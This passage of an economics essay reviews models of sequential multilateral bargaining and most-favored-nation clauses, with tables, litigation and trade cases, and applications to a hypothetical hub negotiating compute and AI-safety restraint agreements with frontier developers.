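If the hub can return to a partner, there are many equilibria, and in some of them the partners force a delay, though always a finite one. The longest possible delay grows without limit as the parties become more patient, but even very patient partners end up clearly worse off than if the hub had never approached anyone. Partners that can coordinate their refusals may therefore gain time, but they cannot delay the hub forever. These results depend on the assumption that each signature hurts those who remain, so they apply much better to a scramble for scarce chips than to restraint.

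Möller (2007), in *The timing of contracting with externalities*, finds that the hub does best by contracting with all partners at once if the externalities on a partner weaken as that partner's own contract grows. If the externalities strengthen instead, the hub may do better by negotiating with partners one at a time, because this lowers their outside options.

### Collective hold-up

In Segal's model and in the examples so far, the hub names the price and partners can only accept or refuse. Iaryczower and Oliveros (2022), in *Collective Hold-Up*, allow partners to name it too. Their model rests on these assumptions:

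- The hub needs signatures from some, but not all, of a group of identical partners.
- In each round it meets one unsigned partner at random. With a fixed probability the hub makes the offer, and otherwise the partner does. This probability measures the hub's bargaining power.
- A partner that agrees receives its payment at once and cannot withdraw.
- When the hub has enough signatures, it receives a benefit and so does each signer. Non-signers may gain or lose.
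- Everybody knows all of this, there is no deadline, and partners in the same position behave in the same way.

Suppose that the hub needs two of three partners. Completion is worth 10 to the hub and 1 to each partner, signed or not, and everybody values a payoff in the next round at 90% of the same payoff today. If partners make all the offers, the talks go as follows:

1. When the hub needs only one more signature, the partner it meets asks for the full 10. The hub gains nothing by refusing, because the next partner would ask for the same.
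2. The hub foresees this, so it pays nothing for the first signature.
3. The first signer ends up with only the 1 that it gets from completion. The other two have an equal chance of being the last signer. One of them gets 11 and the other gets 1, for an average of 6.
4. Each partner would therefore rather let another go first. In equilibrium, the partner that the hub meets agrees to be first only once in 30 rounds.

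This is a hold-up problem like the one in Battaglini and Harstad's model, but here the investment is the early signatures, and later signers capture the return. The outcome changes sharply when the hub makes some of the offers:

| Share of offers the hub makes | Expected rounds until the first signature | Each partner expects | The hub expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 1.0 | 0 |
| A quarter | 1 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
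| Half | 1 | 1.8 | 6.4 |
| All | 1 | 0.8 | 9.4 |

Partners do better if the hub makes half the offers than if they make all of them. They get a smaller share of the hub's benefit, but they no longer destroy most of that benefit by waiting. Iaryczower and Oliveros find more generally that when the hub values completion highly, partners are best off giving up considerable bargaining power. The last row shows that they would not want to give up all of it.

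The more a hub wants completion, the longer it waits, provided partners have enough bargaining power to cause delay. In the example, when partners make all the offers, the expected wait rises from 30 rounds to 300 if completion is worth 100 to the hub. In the general model, the delay grows without limit as the hub's benefit grows. A hub that keeps stressing how urgently it needs an agreement may therefore lengthen the talks.

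The delay affects the early signatures. Talks may slow further as they proceed, but they can also reach a point after which the remaining partners sign immediately. As the hub's bargaining power increases, fewer stages involve delay.

Punishing outsiders helps less here than it did in the three-developer example. If the partner left unsigned at the end loses 5 instead of gaining 1, the expected wait falls from 30 rounds to 12. Some delay remains because the chance to be the last signer and collect 11 is still worth the risk of exclusion. Iaryczower and Oliveros find that delay can occur whether outsiders gain, lose or are unaffected.

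The assumption that signers benefit from completion is important because negotiations break down in an extension where they gain nothing from it or lose by it. Restraint could easily be such a case, since a developer might lose more by complying than it gains from the safety of others.

### The stronger partner or the weaker one first

Münster and Reisinger (2026), in *Sequencing Bilateral Negotiations with Externalities*, ask which of two partners a hub should approach first when the partners differ only in bargaining strength. As in the previous model, a stronger partner is one that is more likely to make the offer. The second partner can see the terms of the first deal, and nobody can renegotiate.

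Joint surplus, the total gain of all three parties, is highest when the hub negotiates with the stronger partner first. The hub will keep only part of the joint gain from the second deal, so it and the first partner give too little weight to how their terms affect that deal. If the second partner is weak, the hub keeps a larger part, and the effect gets more weight in the first negotiation. This is true whether each partner's signing helps or harms the other. If the first deal would be the same in either order, the joint surplus is also the same.

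The hub's own preference depends on the externality between the partners. If each partner is worse off when the other signs, the hub also prefers to start with the stronger one. If each is better off when the other signs, the hub often prefers to start with the weaker one, even though this may reduce the total.

An example with a yes-or-no decision shows why. Suppose a contract is worth 3 to a partner that signs alone and 5 to each partner if both sign. In talks with the hub, the stronger partner makes the offer 80% of the time and the weaker partner 20%. Both sign in either order, so the total value is always 10, but the hub expects 4.92 if it starts with the weaker partner and 3.72 if it starts with the stronger one. When the hub makes the first offer, it can charge the first partner the full 5, including the 2 that depend on the second signature. When the first partner makes the offer,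 it leaves the hub only what the hub could get from the other partner alone, when a contract is worth 3. The hub therefore wants to start with the partner to whom it is more likely to make the offer, which here is the weaker one.

Practical guides to negotiation often advise signing the easy parties first when each party benefits from the others' agreement. The model supports this advice from the hub's point of view. But where the size of each contract can vary, the hub may take a larger share of a much smaller total. Münster and Reisinger find cases in which almost none of the large potential gains remain. When partners benefit greatly from each other's agreements, the hub may again prefer to start with the stronger partner.

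They also compare these orders with simultaneous talks. If each partner's signing harms the other, the hub does better by approaching the stronger one first than by talking to both at once. If it benefits the other, simultaneous talks may be best for the hub. A partner in simultaneous talks cannot see if the other negotiation has failed, so the hub can still charge it as if both were going to sign.

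These results all assume that a partner that does not sign is unaffected by the other's contract. They still hold if the effect is small. Free-riding on restraint is such an effect and may be large, so the results are a better guide to selling compute than to negotiating restraint.

### Can small agreements grow into a full one?

Two pairs of parties that have each signed an agreement might later sign a larger one that covers all four. *Does the grand coalition form?* (Heitzig, 2026) models this process without a hub. Any group can propose an agreement, existing groups can sign as members, and the signers share the gain. Ending an inner agreement also ends every larger agreement that contains it.

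In Heitzig's model, a full agreement lasts once the parties reach it, however patient they are. This holds whether ending an agreement requires everyone's consent or a single member can end it. A member that can end an inner agreement could have done so just before signing the full agreement, with the same result, and it would not have signed if it preferred that result.

That sounds more hopeful than Barrett's small coalitions, but exit means something different in the two models. Heitzig's model does not cover a member that withdraws while the others continue, which is how the outsider in the three-developer example got its 6. It also assumes that agreements bind their members while they last and that parties can pay each other any amount.

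Reaching the full agreement is harder to guarantee. Heitzig proves that it happens when there are three parties, when the parties are impatient enough, or when every party prefers every possible full agreement to every smaller arrangement. Outside these and a few other special cases, the parties might form and dissolve smaller agreements forever. Each version of the full agreement can be reached from only one set of existing arrangements, and everybody must sign it. Its terms depend on those arrangements, so parties that dislike the resulting split can refuse and hope for a better starting point.

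Heitzig rules out endless cycles that follow a fixed schedule, but whether random ones can occur is an open question. Patience makes matters worse because patient parties lose almost nothing by spending another round outside the full agreement. Sharing gains according to their long-run value instead of the immediate payoff would help. If every agreement were then worthwhile for its signers as a group, a full agreement among *n* parties would form in at most *n* − 1 steps, whichever exit rule applied.

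The least settled case combines very patient parties, sharing based on immediate payoffs, and a right for any single member to end an agreement. Heitzig considers this the most plausible description of linked carbon markets, which motivated the model, since most treaties let any party leave. Faster rounds of talks have the same effect as greater patience, so automated negotiators would bring bargaining closer to this case.

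## What does a promise of later concessions do to early and late signers?

An MFN clause makes it easier for partners to believe that the hub will not improve its offer, because if the hub gave a late partner better terms, it would also have to pay each earlier signer.

In an invented example, each partner's safety commitment is worth 10 to the hub, *n* partners have already signed for compute worth 4 each, and one partner is left. Without a clause extending later concessions to earlier signers, the hub would give the last partner compute worth up to 10. With the clause, giving the last partner *y* obliges the hub to top up each earlier signer by *y* − 4. The hub avoids a loss only if *y* + *n*(*y* − 4) is at most 10, so the most it will give the last partner is (10 + 4*n*)/(*n* + 1).

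| Earlier signers with the clause | Most the hub will pay the last partner | Top-up to each earlier signer at that price |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | – |
| One | 7 | 3 |
| Three | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Nine | 4.6 | 0.6 |

The last partner now gains much less by holding out. With three earlier signers, it can get at most 5.5 instead of 10. Each earlier signer also ends up with 5.5 and gets its first 4 sooner, so none of them has a reason to compete for last place.

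The clause promises equal terms among signers, but it does not reduce free-riding on restraint. In the earlier three-developer example, the outsider would still get 6 by staying out and 5 by joining.

Early signers can, however, free-ride on each other's bargaining. Suppose it costs a partner 1, in lawyers and lost time, to push the price up from 4 to 5.5. If the last partner does so, it gains 0.5 after costs, while each earlier signer gains 1.5 and pays nothing. Every partner would therefore rather sign at 4 with a clause promising later concessions and let somebody else bargain. If nobody bargains hard, the hub gets quick signatures and the price stays low.

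When New Mexico settled its antitrust case against Microsoft in 2001, it was promised whatever the other states later obtained, by settlement or at trial. Spier (2003) reports in *The Use of "Most-Favored-Nation" Clauses in Settlement of Litigation* that commentators called this a "free-rider" clause. Spier adds that the arrangement put New Mexico's own recovery at risk, since the other states might have lost.

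### Agreements that the clause prevents

Suppose the last partner's commitment actually costs it 6 and is worth 10 to the hub, so an agreement would create a gain of 4. The hub must also pay each earlier signer a top-up of 2. With one earlier signer, the hub pays 8 in total and keeps 2. With two, it pays 10 and keeps nothing. With three, it would have to pay 12, so it does not sign, and everyone loses the last partner's restraint.

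The more clauses the hub has granted, the closer its highest possible offer comes to 4, and the more partners it shuts out. This is a serious drawback in AI safety because partners that would lose little from restraint tend to sign first. Those left at the end are likely to be the ones that would lose the most, and they may include the developers whose restraint matters most.

The earlier signers could solve the problem by waiving their clauses. If all three did so for 1 each, the hub would pay 9 in total and keep 1, and nobody would be worse off. But if two accept and the third refuses, the third collects its full top-up of 2, so each would rather be the one that refuses. Spier describes the same difficulty in lawsuits with many plaintiffs, each of whom has an incentive to keep the original agreement and hope for a payout. A clause that discourages parties from holding out before they sign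 can therefore encourage them to hold out when they renegotiate.

The hub could also sign the expensive partner first. An MFN clause covers only better terms granted later, so a hub that pays 6 to its first partner and 4 to the next three owes no top-ups. However, partners that know about the 6 will ask for the same, and the clause gives the hub no reason to refuse. The clause also does not prevent the divide-and-conquer offers described earlier, in which A receives 4 and B then has to accept 1, because the later terms are worse than the earlier ones.

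### A commitment not to improve the offer

Economists worked out much of this logic for prices. In 1972 Ronald Coase described the problem of a monopolist that sells a durable good. Suppose a seller can supply machines at no cost and has two customers, one who values a machine at 10 and one who values it at 4. The seller would like to charge 10 and sell one machine, but after that sale it can earn another 4 by cutting the price to 4. The first customer foresees this and waits for the lower price.

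David Butz showed in 1990 that a best-price guarantee solves the seller's problem. If the seller has promised to refund the difference to earlier customers, cutting the price from 10 to 4 earns it 4 from the second customer but costs it 6 in a refund to the first. The seller therefore keeps the price at 10, and the first customer has no reason to wait. The second customer goes without a machine that would have cost nothing to supply. A hub has the seller's problem in reverse, since it is tempted to raise its offer after the partners willing to accept less have signed.

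Thomas Cooper's 1986 work on these guarantees concerns rivalry between sellers. A seller that owes refunds to past customers is slower to cut its price, so its competitors can keep theirs high too. A speech from the FTC, a US competition authority, uses these clauses to illustrate how agreements between a supplier and its customers can reduce competition. Similarly, two rival compute suppliers that had both granted MFN clauses would probably compete less hard for the next partner.

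Spier applies the idea to lawsuits, where it produces a less one-sided result. Her model works as follows:

1. One defendant faces a very large number of plaintiffs. Each plaintiff knows what a court would award it, while the defendant knows only how the awards are spread across the whole group.
2. The defendant makes everyone the same offer early on, and can make a new one shortly before trial. Waiting costs both sides something, and a trial costs them more.
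3. Suppose everybody with a weak claim accepted the early offer. Only strong claims would remain, and the defendant would raise its offer to settle some of them. The early settlers would regret not having waited.
4. Without a clause, some plaintiffs with weak claims therefore hold back until just before the trial, although waiting is a pure waste.
5. With a clause, a higher late offer would oblige the defendant to top up everybody who had settled early. It does not raise its offer, and everyone who is going to settle does so at once.

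The defendant always gains from the clause. Its effect on the number of settlements depends on how the claims are distributed. In one of Spier's examples, the average award is 100 with a standard deviation of 15, a trial costs the two sides 40 in total, and waiting costs them 10. Without the clause, 49% of plaintiffs settle early, 42% settle late and 9% go to trial. With it, 83% settle early and 17% go to trial. The extra trials, 8% of cases, cost 50 each including the wait, or 4 per plaintiff, while avoiding late settlements saves 4.2 per plaintiff. The clause therefore reduces total costs slightly in this example, but it increases them when Spier lowers the standard deviation to 5.

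The clause leads to more trials in this example because the defendant offers less. Few plaintiffs have claims much above the average, so a defendant without a clause can reduce the number of costly late settlements by offering more at the start. The clause eliminates late settlements, so the defendant no longer has this reason to offer more. If stronger claims were more common than weaker ones around the point where plaintiffs stop settling, the clause would instead raise the offer and the number of settlements.

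If most of a hub's partners have similar costs and a few have much higher ones, the clause would therefore lead to earlier signatures but leave more partners out. That could be a bad trade in AI safety, because a developer that never signs keeps creating the risk the agreement was meant to reduce, whereas a lawsuit that doesn't settle still ends in a judgment.

Spier's result also depends on having many plaintiffs. With only one, the clause has no effect, because there are no earlier settlers to top up. With a few, it commits the defendant only partially, because if all of them happen to refuse the early offer, nothing deters the defendant from improving it. Frontier AI has few developers, so a hub would need to sign some of them before the clause could help it with the rest.

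A hub may want the clause even if it expects to pay out under it. If it doesn't know how much its partners would lose by accepting restraint, it can start with a low offer. Partners that would lose little can safely accept, because they will receive any later increase. The hub can learn something about the remaining partners from the number that accept, then raise its offer once to the right level. In Spier's version of this argument, delay does almost no harm. If delay is harmful, as it may be with AI, the time it takes to learn from a low first offer is a drawback.

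### Early signers against late ones

The clause can also transfer value from late partners to early ones. Cooper and Fries argued in 1991 that a seller can use it to get more from the buyers it bargains with. A hub and its early partners can do the same to a late partner, because the clause gives the hub a good reason to refuse high demands.

In *Exploiting Future Settlements*, Daughety and Reinganum (2002) study this with one defendant who bargains with two plaintiffs in turn. Each plaintiff knows what its own claim is worth, but the defendant does not. The plaintiff demands a sum, and the defendant must either accept it or go to trial. Suppose the first plaintiff settled for 4 with an MFN clause, and a trial against the second would cost the defendant 10, including its court costs. The second plaintiff would demand 10 without the clause. With it, the second plaintiff demands 7, halfway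 between 4 and 10, as the formula above gives for one earlier signer.

The clause leaves the defendant neither better nor worse off, because each plaintiff demands everything that the defendant would pay to avoid a trial. The later plaintiff never gains from the clause, and loses if its claim is larger than the first plaintiff's.

An early plaintiff with an MFN clause may receive a top-up, and the defendant is also more likely to accept its original demand. A plaintiff with a weak claim is tempted to pretend it is strong, and the defendant discourages this by refusing high demands more often than low ones. With the clause, a plaintiff has less to gain by exaggerating, because one that has already settled for a high sum can expect a smaller top-up, so the defendant can refuse less often. By the same logic, a developer with an MFN clause has less reason to exaggerate its safety testing costs.

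Daughety and Reinganum show that the early plaintiff gains in both ways if, for example, claims are spread evenly over a range. In that case the clause also lowers expected trial costs, even in the later dispute, because the second plaintiff demands less. Only the largest later claims go to trial more often.

These benefits require private information. *Tied to the Mast* (Spier, 2003) also considers plaintiffs who bargain in turn when everybody knows what each claim is worth. Daughety and Reinganum point out that every case would then settle without a clause. The clause can therefore only lead to more trials. The partner whose commitment costs 6 is in this position.

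The two lines of work differ mainly in who makes the offers and whether plaintiffs can wait. In Spier's model, the defendant makes the offers and gains from the clause, which it uses to stop plaintiffs from waiting. In Daughety and Reinganum's model, plaintiffs make the demands and cannot change when they bargain. The second model's results are therefore a good guide to how the clause divides the gains, but not evidence that it makes anybody sign sooner.

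Drug-patent settlements raise a similar dispute about who bears the burden of protecting an early signer. A company that makes a generic drug often settles with the brand-name producer by agreeing on a date when it may start selling. A most-favored entry clause lets that company start earlier if a later settler gets an earlier date. The later settler then has less to gain from fighting for an early date, because it would have to share the market with the first company from the start. Drake and McGuire (2022), in *Most-Favored Entry Clauses in Drug Patent Litigation Settlements*, examine whether such a clause can amount to a payment for delaying competition. Elzinga, Kovacheva and Saravia (2024), three consultants who have an interest in the question because they have worked on expert testimony in drug antitrust cases, replied in *Most-Favored Entry Clauses in Drug-Patent Litigation Settlements*.

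### Does the clause stop opportunism?

In the earlier chip example, the hub's sale of 40 chips to B cut the revenue A earned with its 20 chips from 1,000 to 800. An MFN clause that let A exchange its contract for B's, with 40 chips at the higher sum B paid, would not have helped A. With 80 chips in use, the price would fall to 20. A would earn 40 × 20 = 800, the same as it earns by keeping its 20 chips, but would have to pay more, so it would never use the clause.

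McAfee and Schwartz (1994), in *Opportunism in Multilateral Vertical Contracting*, reach the same conclusion in a more general setting. A supplier sells to competing firms, charging each a fixed fee and a price per unit. After the first firm has paid its fee, the supplier can offer the second a lower unit price for a higher fee, which gives the second firm an advantage. They find that clauses entitling the first firm to the second firm's fee and unit price generally cannot prevent this.

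Marx and Shaffer (2004), in *Opportunism in multilateral vertical contracting*, disagree and show that the clause can lead to the outcome that is best for the supplier and the firms together. The disagreement appears to depend on the first contract. If A already holds the terms that would be best for all three, the hub and B can gain by undercutting them. But the hub can give A a first contract that gives it very little, plus the right to switch to whatever terms B gets. A then has nothing to lose, and the hub chooses B's terms knowing that both partners will end up with them.

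This solution requires the hub to plan the whole sequence in advance, and A to accept a nearly empty contract and trust that a better one will follow. A developer that needs chips now would probably refuse such a contract. The solution works best when A and B serve partly different customers, because the hub then earns more by supplying both than by supplying one.

The clause must also cover everything the later partner gives and receives. In Bagwell and Staiger's model of tariff negotiations, equal treatment applies to the tariff but not to side payments, and the first partner cannot change its own tariff after the second deal. Under these conditions, opportunism is so severe that sequential agreements cannot reach an efficient outcome.

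A may not even find out what B received. An early signer that cannot see later contracts gains little from a clause, so the clause should require their disclosure, at least to an independent auditor if the terms are confidential.

### The tobacco settlements of 1997 and 1998

The clearest case of a large payout under MFN clauses comes from lawsuits that US states brought against tobacco companies. The states wanted to recover what they had spent on health care for smokers, a legal theory that no court had yet tested. Mississippi, Florida and Texas each settled with an MFN clause. Minnesota, which had sued in August 1994, settled in May 1998 on better terms, which triggered all three clauses. Daughety and Reinganum give these dates and sums:

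| State | Filed | Settled | Original sum | Added after Minnesota settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mississippi | May 1994 | July 1997 | $3.6 billion | $550 million |
| Florida | February 1995 | August 1997 | $11.3 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Texas | March 1996 | January 1998 | $15.3 billion | $2.3 billion |

The companies therefore paid $4.65 billion to states that had already settled, on top of what they paid Minnesota. The clauses made the Minnesota agreement much more expensive but did not prevent it. Each early state received about 15% more than its original sum. For states of such different sizes, equal terms evidently meant a similar proportion rather than a similar amount. A compute agreement would also have to specify what equal terms means.

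The remaining 46 states joined the Master Settlement Agreement, proposed in November 1998. Observers generally regard its terms as less favorable than those the first four states got, so the states that waited longest did not do best. Minnesota did well by settling after three other states but before the remaining 46.

This is good evidence that companies honor such clauses when billions of dollars are at stake and a court can enforce them, but weaker evidence that the clauses made anybody settle sooner. Three states settled within about six months, which is consistent with the clause having made it safer to go first. But the industry was also promoting a federal bill to deal with the claims, and that effort, which failed in the Senate in June 1998, may have affected the timing as much as the clauses did. There is also no way to tell how much more Minnesota would have received if the companies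 had owed nothing to the other three states.

Daughety and Reinganum argue that the early states designed their clauses to profit from later settlements. The Master Settlement Agreement also had a clause, which they presume was meant to keep the remaining states in the agreement and avoid further delay.

### Ways around the clause

The hub has a strong financial reason to improve a late partner's terms without triggering the most-favored-nation (MFN) clause. In 2000, five record labels sued MP3.com, an online music service, for copyright infringement. Four settled for a reported $20 million each, with MFN clauses. The fifth, Universal, refused and later obtained $50 million.

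If the clauses had applied, MP3.com would have owed the other four labels another $30 million each, raising the total cost of Universal's $50 million award to $170 million. But the clauses covered only settlements, and Universal's award took the form of a court judgment, although the two sides had negotiated the sum in the judge's chambers. The other labels argued that the judgment was really a settlement, but they lost.

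A hub could do something similar by offering concessions that the clause does not cover. If the clause covers only chips, the hub can give the last partner chips worth 4 and a loan guarantee worth 2. In the earlier example, this saves an agreement with a partner who loses 6 by committing, without taking anything from the early signers. But once partners expect such side payments, holding out for one becomes worthwhile again. Broadening the clause would protect early signers better but block more good agreements.

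### Scope, expiry, size limits and matching

The scope of a clause determines which later agreements trigger it. Florida's tobacco clause covered pre-verdict settlements with other government plaintiffs, except the federal government. The nuclear agreement between the United States and the United Arab Emirates limits the comparison to other countries in the Middle East. A narrower scope lets the hub offer different terms to different kinds of partners, and Spier suggests a separate clause for each group if the groups are easy to tell apart.

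Vague boundaries lead to litigation. Settlements often exclude parties that are not "similarly situated", and in a US price-fixing case over vitamins, a vitamin blender argued that its position was unique and that it deserved more than the rest. In another price-fixing case, over cardboard containers, the defendants held the MFN clauses, which entitled them to a refund if others later settled for less. When the plaintiffs accepted smaller sums from defendants in financial difficulty, the early settlers demanded refunds. The court decided that the clause did not cover hardship cases. A hub that expects to offer poorer states easier terms should write that exception into the first agreement, with a test that outsiders can check.

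An expiry date limits the hub's liability but gives it a reason to postpone its most generous agreements. With one earlier signer and a last partner whose commitment costs 6, the hub gains 2 if it signs now and 4 if it signs after the clause has expired. At a discount rate of 10% a year, it would rather wait if expiry is less than about seven years away. The last partner also has a reason to wait, since it could then hold out for up to 10 instead of 7. A clause that ends once every partner in a named group has signed would be better, because it gives nobody a date to wait for.

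A size limit, like the one in South Korea's clause on US chip tariffs, exempts smaller agreements, so a hub can give a small partner generous terms without improving those of its large partners. But the limit also restores the small partner's incentive to hold out, and a hub could evade the clause by splitting one large agreement into several small ones. The limit should therefore apply to the combined size of all agreements with the same partner and its affiliates.

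The clause becomes conditional if early signers must match the last signer's obligations to receive the same concessions. Suppose the last partner receives 6 instead of 4 because it also accepts a six-month delay before each release, and each partner's commitment to this delay is worth 3 to the hub. Whenever an early signer accepts the same delay for another 2, the hub gains 1, so top-ups are no longer an obstacle to the last agreement.

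Matching does not help if the last partner makes the same commitments as everyone else but finds them more burdensome. To handle this case, the clause could let a majority of its holders waive it for all of them. With three earlier signers, two could accept 1 each and bind the third to the same terms, so no single holder could block the agreement.

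## What do trade models predict when countries negotiate one pair at a time?

A trade agreement contains at least two tariffs, one for each side, and an equal-terms rule usually covers only the hub's tariff. A hub and a late partner can therefore hurt an early partner without treating it unequally. *Backward Stealing and Forward Manipulation in the WTO*, a 2004 working paper that Bagwell and Staiger published in a journal in 2010, shows how this can happen and how the hub can instead exploit the late partner.

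### The model

Country A is the hub. It buys cloth from B and C and pays for it with machines, while B and C do not trade with each other. Under the MFN rule, A must charge the same tariff on cloth from both. The talks go as follows:

1. A proposes to B a cap on A's tariff, a cap on B's tariff and a transfer between them. B accepts or refuses.
2. A makes C a similar proposal. It may lower its own cap further but may not raise it. C accepts or refuses.
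3. Each country sets any tariff it likes up to its cap.

Everyone can see the earlier deal, and in the basic version nobody can reopen it. Bagwell and Staiger allow governments to care about national income or favored industries, and assume only that each wants better terms of trade, meaning a higher price for its exports relative to its imports. An outcome is efficient if no government could do better by its own goals without another doing worse, so it may include tariffs.

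The transfer is the least realistic part, since trade agreements rarely include explicit payments. But governments trade other concessions that work like payments. Bagwell and Staiger's example is the intellectual property agreement of the Uruguay Round, the GATT talks of 1986–94. Many observers see it as a transfer from developing to industrialized countries in return for better market access.

This model does not include the passage of time, so signing late does not in itself help or hurt any country. It shows how the order of talks affects the content of the agreements.

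### How A and C take value from B

Suppose A and B have signed, and A and C are about to agree on terms that would be efficient for all three. B and C each sell A 100 units of cloth. A asks C to cut its tariff on machines slightly more than planned. C buys more machines and pays for them by exporting more cloth, which lowers the price of cloth by, say, 0.1.

A saves 0.1 on each of 200 units, a gain of 20. B and C lose 10 each. The gains and losses cancel because, at an efficient starting point, a very small tariff change has almost no effect on the total. A can pay C 15, which leaves A and C each 5 better off and B 10 worse off.

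A has not changed its own tariff, so it has treated B and C equally throughout. The MFN rule does not cover the payment to C, and B is not present to object. Bagwell and Staiger prove that A and C can do this from any efficient starting point of the kind they consider. The result holds even if A does not make all the offers, as long as A and C use up every gain available to the two of them.

B can foresee this and demand better terms in the first deal. But whatever those terms are, A and C will still push C's tariff below its efficient level, so the three countries together end up with less than they could have had.

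Without transfers, the rule gives B some protection, because A must cut its own tariff to get a cut from C, and B benefits from A's cut too. But C's cut still lowers the price of B's cloth, and B can lose more from this than it gains from A's cut. Bagwell and Staiger (1999), in *Multilateral Trade Negotiations, Bilateral Opportunism and the Rules of GATT*, find that if tariffs have no caps, only one of the efficient outcomes possible under the rule is safe from such deals. When governments maximize national income, that outcome is free trade. Caps make more of the efficient outcomes safe, but not all of them.

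If countries can also pay each other directly, even this limited protection disappears, because a common tariff combined with separate payments can achieve whatever separate tariffs could. Bagwell and Staiger therefore urge caution about proposals to make direct payments a formal part of the WTO system.

### How A and B weaken C

Now suppose B has full protection, so that a deal between A and C may not leave B worse off than if those talks had failed. This protection ends the opportunism, but A can still gain at a partner's expense in another way.

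If C refuses to sign, it still trades with A under whatever tariff A agreed with B. A low tariff in the first deal therefore gives C much of what it wants for nothing. A high one makes refusal unattractive, and C will then accept a worse offer. An example with invented payoffs shows why A might want the high tariff:

| A's tariff in the deal with B | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12 | 10 | 8 | 30 |
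| High | 14 | 10 | 3 | 27 |

A gains 2 by holding back on tariff cuts, C loses 5, and the joint gain falls by 3. B is no worse off, because A raises its transfer to compensate B for the higher tariff. If B had some bargaining power, it would share in A's gain.

A could lower its tariff again when it negotiates with C, but this would not undo all the damage. The first deal has already set B's transfer at a level that suits the high tariff. If A then lowered its tariff, B would be better off than its protection requires, and A and C would have a reason to take back the excess by distorting C's tariff.

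A cannot do the same to B, because only the later partner faces terms that are already in place. If B refuses, its payoff depends on what A and C then agree, and A cannot credibly promise at the start to make that deal bad for B.

The outcome can still be efficient if C is small enough compared with B. C's payoff cannot fall below what it would get without trade. If A can threaten a small C with that minimum and still reach an efficient agreement, A has nothing more to gain from a distortion. Bagwell and Staiger regard this as a special case and expect inefficiency under many plausible conditions. They also cite Nuno Limão's finding that governments may hold back concessions under the MFN rule because they expect to sign a preferential agreement later with goals outside trade.

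### Renegotiation

The high tariff hurts C only because it stays in force if C refuses. Bagwell and Staiger therefore add another stage. If C refuses, A may propose new terms to B, and it will choose the terms that suit it best at that point. C's outside option now depends on this later deal, so the tariff in the original deal no longer matters to C.

Suppose C would get 7 after such a renegotiation. A cannot change that amount by starting with a high tariff, so it has no reason to give up the 3 units of joint gain. It makes an efficient agreement instead and keeps 30 − 10 − 7 = 13. Compared with the high-tariff case, A is 1 worse off and C is 4 better off.

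GATT practice is similar. Within a round of talks, pairs of countries treat their early deals as tentative and can revise them if negotiations with others go badly. Between rounds, members can renegotiate their tariff commitments under formal procedures.

This remedy can fail if A prefers to have no deal with B when it bargains with C. Once B has signed, C settles for 7. If C would get 9 with no agreements, A is therefore better off signing with B first. But if C would get only 5 with no agreements, A might make B an offer that B is certain to refuse, and then bargain with C alone. Bagwell and Staiger call this the bypass problem. It does not arise if A is about as strong as its partners in a tariff war. Bagwell and Staiger also acknowledge that, in a broader model, easy renegotiation might discourage countries from making serious commitments.

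### Reciprocity and compensation

Renegotiation protects C but not B, which needs reciprocity instead. A trade bargain is reciprocal when it raises each country's imports and exports by equal amounts. This keeps the participants' terms of trade fixed, and under the MFN rule it protects the absent party as well, although critics often dismiss reciprocity as bad economics because it treats a country's own tariff cuts as a sacrifice.

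Suppose A's tariff cut alone would raise the price of cloth by 0.2, and C's alone would lower it by 0.2. If they make both cuts, the price stays the same. B faces a lower tariff in A's market but more competition from C's cloth, so it sells as much as before at the same price. It therefore neither loses from the deal nor free-rides on it.

Both rules are needed. Without reciprocity, A can buy a one-sided tariff cut from C, as it did above. If countries follow reciprocity but not the MFN rule, A and C can exchange balanced concessions that exclude B, and B loses sales to C.

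A more direct rule would forbid A and C from changing the volume of trade between A and B. Bagwell and Staiger show that this would also end the opportunism. But A would have to adjust its tariff on B's goods by just the right amount after every deal with another country. Reciprocity and the MFN rule together have the same effect, but A and C need to look only at their own trade.

Countries do not always follow reciprocity, so B also needs a way to respond when they don't. In the last version of the model, if a deal between A and C worsens B's terms of trade, B may raise its tariff above its cap until it has restored them. A then has no reason to pay C 15 to lower the price of cloth, because B's response would raise the price again.

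B's right has a counterpart in Article XXIII of GATT, which lets a member complain that another member's action has "nullified or impaired" a benefit it was promised, even if the action broke no rule. Dispute panels have required that the two countries negotiated a reciprocal concession, that a later action damaged the complainant's market access, and that the complainant could not reasonably have anticipated that action.

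The last condition is awkward here because B knows that A will negotiate with others. Bagwell and Staiger answer that B can expect those deals to respect reciprocity and may complain if they do not. For example, the United States objected to later European tariff preferences for Mediterranean citrus, and Europe objected to a later semiconductor agreement between the United States and Japan.

This kind of compensation works only if B is large enough for its response to matter. If B is very small compared with C, its tariff may not move the world price back. If B is very small compared with A, A might accept a tariff war with B to get a better deal with C. Foot-dragging, too, is harmless only when the later partner is small, so both problems are less serious if the hub negotiates with its larger partner first. GATT's "principal supplier" practice, under which the largest exporters of a product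 typically negotiate first, is consistent with this order.

Ralph Ossa found in 2014 that reciprocity is less effective at preventing free-riding if countries sell different varieties of a product. If A and C exchange balanced tariff cuts, demand for B's variety can still change. In Ossa's model, B gains from this, so free-riding returns. The effect grows as goods under the same tariff differ more. According to Bagwell and Staiger, WTO members usually define tariff categories narrowly, which should limit the effect, whereas Ossa had to use broad industries in his calculations.

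In their 2004 paper, Bagwell and Staiger show when sequential deals fall short of the best outcome, but they leave the size of the losses to later research. A government would also want to know that size when deciding whether to insist on these safeguards.

### Does free-riding block agreement?

*International Trade Bargaining and the Most‐Favored‐Nation Clause* (Ludema, 1991) reaches a far more optimistic conclusion about the MFN rule. In the model, three countries bargain over tariffs, and any two of them may sign without the third, which then gets their tariff cuts without making any of its own. Yet the three countries always reach an efficient agreement that includes them all.

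*Economic and Legal Aspects of the Most Favoured Nation Clause* (Horn and Mavroidis, 2001), a survey of this literature, describes the rules of the game. One country makes an offer to the other two, who answer at the same time. If both accept, the talks end. If both refuse, another country makes an offer. If only one accepts, it learns that the third has refused and can then confirm a two-country deal or withdraw. If it withdraws, another country makes the next offer. The chance to withdraw reflects a GATT practice that lets a country make its acceptance depend on what others do.

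The earlier example of a three-party pact shows why the second chance matters. A pact of two was worth 2 to each member and 6 to the outsider, while a pact of three was worth 15 in total. Suppose that the parties can divide the 15 as they like, that each is equally likely to make the next offer, and that a new round costs everyone a tenth of their payoff. Each then expects 5 from a new round, which is worth 4.5 today:

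1. A offers B and C 4.5 each and keeps 6.
2. If C refuses in the hope of getting 6 as an outsider, B can confirm a pact with A for 2 or withdraw and expect 4.5. It withdraws.
3. C therefore gets 4.5 by refusing, the same as by accepting, and has no reason to refuse.

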